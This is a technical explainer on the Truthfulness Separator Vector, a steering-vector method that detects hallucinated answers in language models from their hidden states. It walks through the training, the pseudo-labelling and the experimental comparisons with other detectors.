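# Truthfulness Separator Vector: a steering vector for detecting hallucinations in language models

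## Detecting hallucinations from a model's hidden states

The Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) is a method for detecting when a large language model hallucinates, that is, gives an answer that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. After the model answers a question, the method adds one learned list of numbers to the model's internal representation of the text, which makes correct and hallucinated answers easier to tell apart. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced TSV in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. They posted a preprint in March 2025, presented a version titled *How to Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection?* at an ICLR 2025 workshop, and published the full paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that July.

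Newer models still hallucinate. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share on which it guessed wrong instead of declining to answer. A model that got 70 out of 100 questions right and had this rate on the other 30 would give about 18 wrong answers. Astra also ranked second among all models for factual knowledge on the same test, so a model with broad factual knowledge can still guess often.

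### The task and how researchers score it

In Park and colleagues' setup, the detector receives a question and the model's finished answer, and returns a truthfulness score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold. Answers that score at or above it count as truthful, and the rest count as hallucinated. The detector scores the answer as a whole, without identifying which words are wrong, and doesn't look anything up. The paper calls an answer "truthful" if it matches a reference answer, regardless of whether the model is being honest.

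The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen truthful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%.

Suppose a detector scores three truthful answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two hallucinated answers at 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one truthful and one hallucinated answer, the detector orders five correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is halved, and it doesn't help in choosing a threshold. It also differs from accuracy. With the threshold at 0.5, this detector judges only three of the five answers correctly.

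### Hidden states and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the TSV experiments, this list has about 4,000 numbers.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the layers connect. Each token starts as a vector. A layer takes that vector, computes a result and adds it back to the vector, and the next layer takes the sum. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a prediction of the next token.

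Each layer adds to the hidden states, and researchers with access to the model can do the same. A steering vector is a fixed vector that they add to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing its weights. Adding it at one layer changes the results of every later layer.

Detectors also need a single vector to represent a whole text. In models of this type, a token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can incorporate the entire question and answer. Park and colleagues therefore use the last token's hidden state at the final layer, called the last-token embedding.

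Most steering aims to change what a model says. In Inference-Time Intervention, for example, Li and colleagues steered a model towards truthful answers through its attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between tokens. For each head, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's unmodified internal values, to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the heads whose probes did best and, each time the model produced a token, shifted the output of those heads in the "truthful" direction by a chosen multiple of the output's normal spread along that direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers from a model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%, but stronger steering made the answers less helpful.

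The model writes its answer before TSV is applied, so the vector doesn't change the text. The question and answer then run through the model with the vector added at one intermediate layer, and the detector reads the resulting last-token embedding. A badly tuned TSV can therefore make the detector less accurate, but it can't degrade the answer, as Inference-Time Intervention can when it steers too strongly. Removing the vector restores the original model. Park and colleagues believe they were the first to use steering for detection.

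### What the rival detectors measure

Park and colleagues compare TSV with eleven other detectors, which vary a lot in how much access to the model they need. Some need only the text of the answers. Others need the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. The most demanding need hidden states, so outside users of a closed model like GPT-6.2 Astra can't run them on it. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, sorts detectors by the access they need.

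**Token probabilities.** Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens were, on average, under the model that generated it. High perplexity is treated as a sign that the answer may be hallucinated. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, explain that this signal is weak because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A correct answer that contains a rare surname can have higher perplexity than a wrong answer that contains a common one.

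Some methods detect hallucinations by comparing several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. SelfCheckGPT checks whether extra answers support or contradict the main one. Both methods assume that a model's made-up answers will differ each time. This assumption fails if the model keeps repeating the same misconception, and generating the extra answers takes more computation. Park and colleagues drew ten per question.

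**Stated confidence** methods ask the model to judge a proposed answer. One version prompts it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Another asks whether the answer is "True" or "False" and uses the probability the model gives the "True" option.

**Hidden states.** Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, needs no labels at all. It takes a yes-no question, writes it out once with "Yes" and once with "No", and looks for a direction in the hidden states along which the two versions get opposite truth values. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true, training minimises the sum of two penalties:

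(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both versions 50%. Azaria and Mitchell point out that this is awkward to apply to free-form answers because someone has to turn each statement into a question first.

Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA, is the most direct of these detectors. It is a classifier trained on the hidden states that a language model produces as it reads statements known to be true or false. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 such statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. The classifier is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training, so that it could not succeed by learning what true sentences about cities, for example, look like. It labelled 71% to 83% of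 statements correctly, depending on the language model, whereas prompting one of those models with a few worked examples did barely better than chance.

SAPLMA's weakness is that it needs many labelled answers. In the TSV comparison, Park and colleagues trained it with full supervision, using the true label of every answer in the training data, whereas TSV starts from 32 or 64 labelled answers.

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) instead tries to learn from unlabelled answers. Du and Li also co-wrote the TSV paper. A deployed model produces many such answers in normal use, some truthful and some not, and HaloScope sorts them in two steps.

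First, it takes the last-token embedding of each answer, subtracts the average embedding, and finds the few directions along which the answers vary most (the top singular vectors of the data). An answer with centred embedding *f* then gets the score

(1/k) × Σ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²

where v₁ to vₖ are those directions and each σⱼ is a weight that is larger for directions with more variation. In plain words, the score is high when an answer lies far from the centre along the main directions. Du and colleagues treat high scorers as probable hallucinations. In the second step, they train a small classifier on these provisional labels, and that classifier does the detecting from then on.

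Du and colleagues expect hallucinations to lie far from the centre because they assume that most answers are truthful and so dominate the average. This is plausible for a good model on easy questions, but less plausible for a weak model on hard ones, where hallucinations may be the majority. HaloScope also needs some labels, because Du and colleagues use 100 held-out questions to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off score.

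### The case for reshaping hidden states

Park and colleagues criticize all of these detectors for using the model's hidden states unchanged. Developers train language models to predict the next token, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. Park and colleagues argue that this objective doesn't force truthful and hallucinated answers apart, so their embeddings overlap. As evidence, they plot the last-token embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B on test questions from TruthfulQA, where the two classes are thoroughly mixed without TSV but separate when it is added.

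However, Azaria and Mitchell make a decent argument that predicting the next token well requires some internal record of truth. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", the text is fairly likely to call this a misconception, while after the true version it's more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that represents this difference will predict better. Probes do find such a record. In the Inference-Time Intervention experiments, a probe on the best single attention head separated true from false TruthfulQA answers with 83.3% accuracy.

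So ordinary hidden states do carry some usable information about truth. The case for TSV requires only that this information be badly arranged for a detector, which seems reasonable, especially for the final layer. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the last layer mostly serves to pick the next token, and for OPT-6.7B, one of the two models they tested, the 20th of 32 layers worked best. Du and colleagues likewise got their best results from layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-7B. The plot is weaker evidence because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and classes that overlap in it may still be separable in the full space.

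### Datasets, models and labels

Park and colleagues test TSV on short-answer questions from four public datasets. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, TriviaQA comes from trivia websites, SciQ covers science, and NQ Open covers general knowledge. They reserve 25% of each dataset for testing and 100 questions for choosing settings, such as the layer at which to add the vector. They train TSV on the remaining questions, nearly all without labels.

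| Dataset | Questions | Test (25%) | Validation | Left for training (approx.) | Labelled answers for TSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 204 | 100 | 513 | 32 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 2,490 | 100 | 7,370 | 64 |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 650 | 64 |
| NQ Open | 3,610 | 902 | 100 | 2,608 | 64 |

The 100 validation questions also need labels, so the method needs more labelled data for TruthfulQA than the 32 labelled answers. HaloScope can use the same 100 questions, which keeps that comparison fair.

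The main experiments use Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Park and colleagues also run a smaller set of tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. All four models are open, which outside researchers need in order to read and alter their hidden states. The researchers instruct each model to answer concisely.

Every answer then needs a label. Because there are thousands of answers per model, Park and colleagues automate the labeling. They follow Du and colleagues in using BLEURT, a neural network that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. An answer counts as truthful if its BLEURT similarity to the reference answer exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and as hallucinated otherwise.

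## How the vector is added, trained and used to score an answer

Suppose someone asks Llama-3.1-8B which planet is the largest, and the model answers "Saturn". It writes this answer in the ordinary way, with no vector involved. To score it, Park and colleagues run the question and answer through the model together and, at one chosen layer, add the same vector to the hidden state of every token:

h⁽ˡ⁾ ← h⁽ˡ⁾ + λv

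Here, h⁽ˡ⁾ is a token's hidden state at layer l, v is the TSV, and λ is a constant that sets the strength of the shift. The shift carries through the later layers and changes the last-token embedding.

### From embedding to score

The detector divides the last-token embedding by its length, giving a vector r of length one that keeps only the embedding's direction. This discards very little information, because these models rescale their hidden states to a similar length near the end of the network (a step called RMSNorm). Park and colleagues measured unmodified last-token embeddings and found that the lengths clustered around 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and between about 300 and 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

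The detector then compares r with two prototypes, μ_truthful and μ_hallucinated. Each prototype also has length one and is meant to be the average direction of its class's embeddings. The dot product of two vectors of length one is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The truthfulness score is

S = exp(κ μ_truthful · r) / [exp(κ μ_truthful · r) + exp(κ μ_hallucinated · r)]

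The formula comes from the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Points are most likely near a central direction, and the concentration κ sets how tightly they cluster around it. If both classes follow this distribution with the same κ and are equally common, S is the probability that the answer is truthful.

Suppose an answer's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the truthful prototype and 0.20 with the hallucinated one. With κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the two exponentials are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e² ≈ 7.4. The score is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73, so the answer counts as truthful at a threshold of 0.5.

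The two similarities affect the score only through the gap between them, so an answer with similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 would also score 0.73. A larger κ makes the scores more extreme (κ = 100 would turn the same gap into a score above 0.999), but it never changes which of two answers scores higher. Changing κ after training therefore has no effect on AUROC. During training, κ affects how strongly each example changes the vector.

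This scoring rule amounts to a linear classifier that measures how far r points along the direction μ_truthful − μ_hallucinated. If the two classes are mixed together in the final embeddings, the rule can't separate them, so the vector has to do that earlier.

### Why one vector can separate two classes

Adding the same vector to every hidden state at layer l leaves truthful and hallucinated answers exactly as mixed at that layer as they were before. If a and b are the hidden states of a truthful and a hallucinated answer, then (a + λv) − (b + λv) = a − b.

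The separation has to come from the later layers, which are non-linear. For example, a simplified unit might output its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If two answers give it inputs of −3 and −1, it outputs zero for both, and the difference between them is lost. Adding 2 to each input changes them to −1 and 1, so the unit outputs 0 and 1, and later layers can separate the answers.

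The vector v can also act through attention, which compares two tokens' hidden states to determine how much one draws on the other. Adding v to both hidden states introduces new terms into this comparison that combine v with each token's own content. The same shift can therefore change where the last token gets its information, and this change can differ between answers.

The vector only changes how the frozen layers process information already in the hidden states. It doesn't depend on the question, so it can't supply a missing fact such as the size of Jupiter.

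### Training the vector

The first training stage uses only the exemplar set, the 32 or 64 question-answer pairs with known labels. Both v and the prototypes start out random. Training then minimises a standard cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c q(c | rᵢ) log p(c | rᵢ)

N is the number of training answers, rᵢ is the normalised embedding of answer i, and c runs over the two classes. The model's probability for class c is p(c | rᵢ), computed with the same formula as the score, and q(c | rᵢ) is the target. For a labelled exemplar, q is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, so the exemplar's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The answer that scored 0.73 adds about 0.31 to the sum if it is truthful and about 1.31 if it is a hallucination.

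At each step, the optimiser works backwards through the frozen layers to find which changes to v would reduce the loss, and it changes only v. The prototypes follow a separate rule, an exponential moving average:

μ_c ← normalise[α μ_c + (1 − α) r̄_c]

Here r̄_c is the mean of the current embeddings in class c, and "normalise" rescales the result to length one. Park and colleagues set α to 0.99, so a prototype moves only slightly at each update.

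The batch size is 128, so all the exemplars fit into one batch, and 20 epochs (passes through the data) give only 20 updates. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82, a prototype at the end of the first stage still consists mostly of its random starting direction, with the class average contributing around a fifth. With these settings, the prototypes are more like two arbitrary targets than cluster centres, and training mostly works by finding a v that makes the later layers send truthful answers towards one and hallucinated answers towards the other.

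A second stage of 20 epochs adds unlabelled answers, for which the method supplies its own labels.

Training and using the vector take little compute. The vector has one number for each dimension of the hidden state, about 4,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.00005% of the model's parameters. Training and testing together took about 0.1 GPU-hours for each of the two smaller models and about one GPU-hour for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Scoring a new answer takes one extra run through the model.

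### Layer, strength and number of exemplars

The most important setting seems to be the layer. With Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues got the best results from roughly the 4th to the 10th of its 32 layers, and results declined as they moved the vector further up. That fits the explanation above, because a vector added near the top has few non-linear layers left to work through. They chose the layer separately for each model and dataset:

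| Dataset | Layer used in Llama-3.1-8B | Layer used in Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 9 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | 4 | 6 |
| SciQ | 8 | 11 |
| NQ Open | 9 | 6 |

For the larger models they went deeper, to layer 31 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and layer 23 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

They also tried adding the vector to the residual stream, the attention output or the feed-forward output within a layer. The choice made little difference, which is unsurprising because the layer adds both outputs to the residual stream.

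The researchers tried steering strengths (λ) of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and 5 worked best. Their explanation is that a weak shift doesn't separate the classes enough, while a very strong one overwhelms the hidden states. Because v is learned, training could in principle make up for a small λ by making v larger, but the first stage's twenty steps probably leave too little time for that. The optimiser, AdamW, typically moves each number in v by about the learning rate (0.005) per step, or by about 0.1 over the whole stage. With λ = 5, that becomes a shift of up to 0.5. The best λ therefore probably depends on how long training lasts.

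Park and colleagues tested TSV with 8, 16, 32 and 64 exemplars. Eight were too few, but with 32 or 64 the detector performed nearly as well as a version trained with the true label of every answer in the training set. On TruthfulQA, that fully labelled version reached an AUROC of 85.5%, compared with 84.2% for TSV with 32 exemplars and both training stages.

### Comparison with LoRA and LoReFT

Adding a single vector is about the smallest change one can make to a model's processing, so Park and colleagues tested whether a bigger change would improve hallucination detection. They used the same two-stage training with two established fine-tuning methods. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. LoReFT edits the hidden states instead of the weights, as TSV does, but its edit can depend on the input.

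| Model and method | Trained parameters | TruthfulQA AUROC (%) | TriviaQA AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 3.4 million | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoReFT | 32,000 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TSV | 4,000 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA | 2.5 million | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoReFT | 28,000 | 81.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TSV | 3,600 | 87.3 | 79.8 |

TSV has the highest score in every column, but some of the margins are small. On TruthfulQA with Llama, it leads LoRA by 0.6 points, and with only 204 test questions, an AUROC near 84% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. It is safer to conclude that TSV performs as well as LoRA, not better, with about 800 times fewer parameters, which is still a good result.

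LoReFT's 77.5% is more surprising, because LoReFT can learn a constant shift as a special case and acted on the same layer and tokens as TSV, so it could have represented the same solution. The result must come from how it trained. It may have overfitted the small exemplar set, or the training settings may not have suited it. Park and colleagues had tuned those settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs, for TSV, although LoRA had its own learning rate.

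### How much of the gain comes from the vector?

The most striking test in the paper removes the vector and keeps everything else. With Llama-3.1-8B and only the first training stage, the AUROC scores (in %) were:

| | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes without the vector | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| Prototypes with the vector | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |

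Without the vector, the detector is barely better than guessing. Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the hidden states is critical for detection.

The vector is critical for this detector, but other detectors do far better than guessing on the same TruthfulQA test with unmodified hidden states. SAPLMA reached 78.2% with full labels, and HaloScope reached 70.6% without any exemplars, so the unmodified states contained information about truthfulness that the prototypes did not detect.

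The slow prototype update probably explains the low score without the vector. In that case the embeddings are fixed, and training can change only the two prototypes, which remain mostly random after 20 updates. A classifier that measures answers along a mostly random direction should score close to 50%, even if a good direction exists. With the second stage added, the score on TruthfulQA was still only 52.0%.

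A later experiment suggests what better prototypes might do. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) took unmodified hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, computed one average for true answers and another for false ones, and scored each new answer by its position along the line between the two averages. This is close to what TSV's scoring rule would do with accurate prototypes. The method reached 81.5% on TruthfulQA without steering. A linear probe (logistic regression) averaged 89.5% across three models at the last layer and 94.0% at the best layer, while TSV, run from its official code, averaged 81.2%.

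These results undermine the idea that hidden states need reshaping before a simple linear rule can classify them, but they don't show that a plain probe beats TSV at its own task. Lee and colleagues trained the probes on thousands of labelled examples, while TSV had few labels. They also used ready-made true and false answers to each question, whereas TSV was designed for answers that the model writes itself. This second difference matters a lot, because in a small pilot with a Qwen model, the direction that separated the ready-made answers scored 47.7% on the model's own answers, which is no better than chance.

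Steering probably adds something that a well-trained probe would miss, but much less than the jump from 52.2% to 80.9% suggests. In the TSV paper, when both methods had full labels, TSV scored 85.5% on TruthfulQA and the probe SAPLMA scored 78.2%. SAPLMA may be a weak baseline here, since its first layer alone has about a million weights to fit to roughly 500 answers.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, ran a cleaner comparison with a related method. They insert a few learned vectors into the input as if they were extra tokens, rather than adding a vector to the hidden states. The model stays frozen, and a linear classifier is trained on a resulting hidden state. They compared this with a linear probe trained on the same labels, using answers the models had generated. Across three datasets and three sizes of Qwen3 model, the learned vectors improved AUROC by about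 3 to 11 points in eight of nine cases. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 76.2% to 85.6%. In the ninth case, both methods were close to chance.

Even that gap may be slightly overstated, because Mrykhin and Malykh gave their linear probe only a mild penalty on large weights. Lee and colleagues found that a much stronger penalty raised a similar probe from 93.5% to 95.7% on their own data. Still, a better penalty seems unlikely to account for a 9-point gain, and changing the model's processing does appear to help. The experiment doesn't show how much it helps with 32 labels, because the training sets had between 6,473 and 10,000.

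Embeddings can also be reshaped after the model has produced them. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, which shares two authors with TSV, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the model's layers unchanged when scoring an answer and pass the finished embedding through a small learned function. They train the function without truthfulness labels. They slightly alter the model's hidden state just before it answers, check whether the answer changes, and teach the function to separate the changed answers from the unchanged ones. On TruthfulQA, this improved detection by 19.79% over the raw embeddings, to 86.64%. The function can't add information to a finished embedding, so the improvement came from rearranging information the embedding already contained.

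### The missing comparison and the true label budget

Park and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison between TSV and a plain linear probe trained on the same 32 labelled answers. Their no-vector test uses the same labels, but its classifier hardly learns, while SAPLMA learns properly with many more labels. Neither comparison isolates what the vector contributes when labels are scarce, which is the situation TSV was designed for.

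Park and colleagues also used 100 labelled validation questions to choose the layer for each dataset, which brings the total to 132 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, rather than 32, and 164 for each of the other datasets. These make up about a fifth of the questions outside the test set for TruthfulQA and about 2% for TriviaQA, so the claim that TSV needs few labels is much stronger for TriviaQA.

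They also used TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B to choose the other settings, such as λ, κ, α and the learning rate, and kept them for every other dataset and model. The TruthfulQA result with Llama is therefore the most heavily tuned in the paper. The other results are a fairer test, although they still used 100 labels each time to choose the layer. An AUROC measured on so few answers can easily be off by 4 points, so some of the variation in the chosen layers may be noise.

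Someone with 132 labelled answers could train a probe on most of them and hold out a few to choose its layer. Lee and colleagues found that with 200 labels or fewer, a probe restricted to a few directions in the hidden states outperforms one that uses every dimension. A restricted probe trained on the model's own answers would be the right baseline for TSV.

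## How unlabelled answers are given labels and added to the training set

The first training stage uses only 32 or 64 labelled answers, which can't cover every kind of mistake a model makes. Park and colleagues add a second stage that uses the model's unlabelled answers, as HaloScope does. These are easy to collect but expensive to check, so the partly trained detector assigns their labels, called pseudo-labels.

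A detector trained on its own predictions may learn to repeat its mistakes. To guard against this, the method forces the labels to match an expected ratio of truthful to hallucinated answers and trains only on the labels that look most reliable.

### Assigning labels by optimal transport

Park and colleagues label all the answers together using optimal transport, which finds the assignment of answers to classes that best fits the detector's probabilities overall while keeping the proportion of answers in each class fixed. The proportions are fixed because a detector trained on a few dozen examples may lean towards one class. Simply giving each answer its more probable label could then mark far too many answers as truthful.

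Suppose there are M unlabelled answers. For answer m and class c, let P(m,c) be the detector's probability divided by M, and let Q(m,c) be the pseudo-label's probability divided by M. The method chooses Q to minimise

−Σₘ Σ_c Q(m,c) log P(m,c) − ε H(Q)

subject to two constraints:

Σ_c Q(m,c) = 1/M for every answer m

Σₘ Q(m,c) = w_c for each class c

The constraint on answers makes each answer's two label probabilities add up to one. The constraint on classes makes each class c's share of the total label probability equal to w_c, its share of the exemplar set. If 20 of the 32 exemplars are truthful, the truthful label must receive 62.5% of the total probability.

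H(Q) = −Σ Q log Q is the entropy, which is larger when the labels are split more evenly between the classes. Park and colleagues set its weight ε to 0.05, which is low enough that most labels end up close to 0 or 1. The entropy term also makes the problem quick to solve, because the solution must have the form

Q(m,c) = aₘ P(m,c)^(1/ε) b_c

with one scaling factor aₘ per answer and one scaling factor b_c per class. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these factors by setting both b's to 1 and then alternating two updates:

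aₘ ← (1/M) / Σ_c P(m,c)^(1/ε) b_c

b_c ← w_c / Σₘ P(m,c)^(1/ε) aₘ

Updating the a's makes each answer's probabilities add up to one but throws off the class totals. Updating the b's then corrects those totals, which moves the answers' sums away from one again, by a smaller amount each time.

Park and colleagues run three rounds of the algorithm. They took that number and the value of ε from *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020), which used the algorithm to group images without labels. Caron and colleagues divided each batch equally among the prototypes so that the images couldn't all get the same label, and they found three rounds sufficient. Their task was quite different, though, with about 3,000 prototypes instead of two.

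### An example with four answers

Suppose the detector gives four unlabelled answers truthful probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, and half of the exemplars are truthful. Picking the more probable class would label all four truthful. Optimal transport has to label two of them hallucinated, and the cheapest ones to move are the last two:

| Answer | Detector's truthful probability | Pseudo-label | Cross-entropy |
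|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | truthful | 0.11 |
| B | 0.80 | truthful | 0.22 |
| C | 0.60 | hallucinated | 0.92 |
| D | 0.55 | hallucinated | 0.80 |

With ε = 0.05, the algorithm raises each answer's odds of being truthful to the power 1/ε = 20. Answer C's odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 3,300 to 1, while B's odds of 4 to 1 become about a trillion to 1. The class factors then divide all the odds by about 60 million, which flips C and D to "hallucinated" but is far too small a change to flip B. With ε = 1, the labels would be much softer, at 76%, 59%, 35% and 30% truthful.

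The table shows the labels the algorithm eventually reaches. After three rounds, C's label is still about 62% truthful, and it drops below 50% only in the fourth round. Three rounds can therefore be too few to settle the labels of borderline answers, although the next step makes this matter less.

### The confidence filter and retraining

Because the proportions are fixed, some answers, such as C and D, get labels that contradict the detector. If the detector is right about them, those labels are wrong. Park and colleagues therefore compute the cross-entropy between each pseudo-label and the detector's probabilities, using the same formula as in the training loss, and keep the K answers with the lowest values. C is labelled "hallucinated", and the detector gives that label a probability of 0.40, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.40, or about 0.92. If K is 2, the filter keeps A and B and drops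 C and D.

In general, when a label is close to 0 or 1, its cross-entropy is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it agrees with the detector and above 0.69 if it doesn't. Forced labels therefore rank behind nearly all the others and enter the training set only when K is large. This makes the filter a good safeguard, but it also undoes much of what optimal transport did. With a small K, picking the more probable class for each answer would select almost the same answers with the same labels. Park and colleagues don't report that simpler version, so it's unclear how much optimal transport adds.

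The filter also ranks all the answers together instead of ranking each class separately. In the example, the classes had to be split evenly, but both answers it keeps are truthful. If a detector generally assigns higher confidence to truthful answers, the second stage will add mostly truthful ones. Keeping the highest-confidence answers from each class would prevent this.

In the main experiments, K is 128. The selected answers join the exemplars, which keep their true labels, and training continues for another 20 epochs, starting from the first stage's vector and prototypes. The loss is the same as before, with the pseudo-label as the target. The pseudo-labelled answers outnumber the exemplars four to one on TruthfulQA and two to one on the other datasets. The method assigns pseudo-labels only once, so it never corrects a wrong one.

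### How much the second stage helps

With Llama-3.1-8B, the second stage improved AUROC on all four datasets. The last column shows how TSV scored when Park and colleagues gave it the true label of every training answer:

| Dataset | First stage only (%) | Both stages (%) | Gain (points) | All true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 80.9 | 84.2 | 3.3 | 85.5 |
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 84.0 | 3.2 | 87.2 |
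| SciQ | 82.0 | 85.8 | 3.8 | 88.6 |
| NQ Open | 71.2 | 76.1 | 4.9 | 78.0 |

The second stage closes between half and three-quarters of the gap to full labelling, without any new labels. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appears on every dataset, including TriviaQA, which has 2,490 test questions. It depends on a reasonably accurate first-stage detector to supply the pseudo-labels. Without the steering vector, that detector is barely better than guessing, and the second stage changed AUROC by between −0.6 and +3.0 points.

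It's less clear that the gain comes from greater variety, which was the reason for adding the unlabelled answers. The filter picks answers that the detector already classifies confidently, which are probably the ones most like the exemplars. It tends to leave out unusual answers, which could improve the detector the most.

Some of the gain may also come from longer training. With 160 or 192 answers and a batch size of 128, each epoch has two updates instead of one, so the second stage adds 40 updates to the original 20. Training on the exemplars alone for 60 updates would have been a useful comparison.

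### How many answers to add

Park and colleagues varied K and measured both the accuracy of the selected pseudo-labels and the final AUROC:

| K | TruthfulQA label accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA AUROC (%) | TriviaQA label accuracy (%) | TriviaQA AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100 | 83.5 | 100 | 78.3 |
| 64 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 82.8 |
| 128 | 95.3 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| 256 | 89.8 | 84.7 | 87.9 | 82.2 |
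| 512 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 81.0 |

AUROC peaks at K = 128 on TriviaQA and at K = 256 on TruthfulQA. The paper gives only 128 as the peak and attributes the decline after it to noise from too many wrong labels. The two settings differ by only half a point on TruthfulQA, so 128 is still a reasonable choice.

The TruthfulQA result at K = 512 is more surprising. Only about 513 questions were available for training, including the exemplars, so the filter keeps essentially everything at this setting. About 18% of the labels were wrong, yet AUROC was the same as with the 128 most confident answers, which had more accurate labels.

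The reverse happened on TriviaQA, where label accuracy fell by only 2 points between K = 128 and K = 512 while AUROC fell by 3. Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain the drop in AUROC. A larger K also means more updates per epoch and makes the 64 true labels a much smaller share of the training set, and either change could have lowered AUROC.

On TriviaQA, adding only the 32 most confident answers (K = 32) gave an AUROC of 78.3%, below the 80.8% from the first stage alone, even though every added label was correct. Perhaps most of these answers belonged to one class and skewed the training. Ranking both classes together could cause such an imbalance, but Park and colleagues don't report the mix, so this is a guess.

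### Wrong labels

Park and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some of the correct pseudo-labels on the same 128 TruthfulQA answers. About 5% of the pseudo-labels were already wrong before the flipping.

| Wrong pseudo-labels (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 84.2 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 81.3 |

The drop is modest for the detector as a whole, as the paper says. But the first stage alone scored 80.9%, and with a quarter of the labels wrong, the second stage adds only 0.4 points to that instead of 3.3, so it is hardly worth running.

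Real labelling errors may also do more damage than randomly flipped labels. A detector's errors tend to follow a pattern that training can pick up. For instance, the detector may label a whole family of popular misconceptions truthful. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on answers based on supplied documents and found that label errors hurt detection significantly when they depended on the example, but not when they were random. However, in the TruthfulQA result at K = 512, AUROC held up even though the detector had mislabelled about 18% of the added answers. The extra answers may have made up for the damage.

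### Wrong class proportions

Thirty-two exemplars give only a rough estimate of the class proportions. If 40% of a model's answers are hallucinated, the share in a random sample of 32 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Fortunately, the proportions seem to matter little. Park and colleagues kept the exemplars the same and tried four ways of setting w (AUROC in %):

| Proportions used | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, SciQ | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, SciQ |
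|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 83.2 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Estimated from nearest-neighbour labels | 83.7 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 80.6 |
| Taken from the exemplars | 84.2 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 82.0 |
| True proportions | 84.3 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 82.6 |

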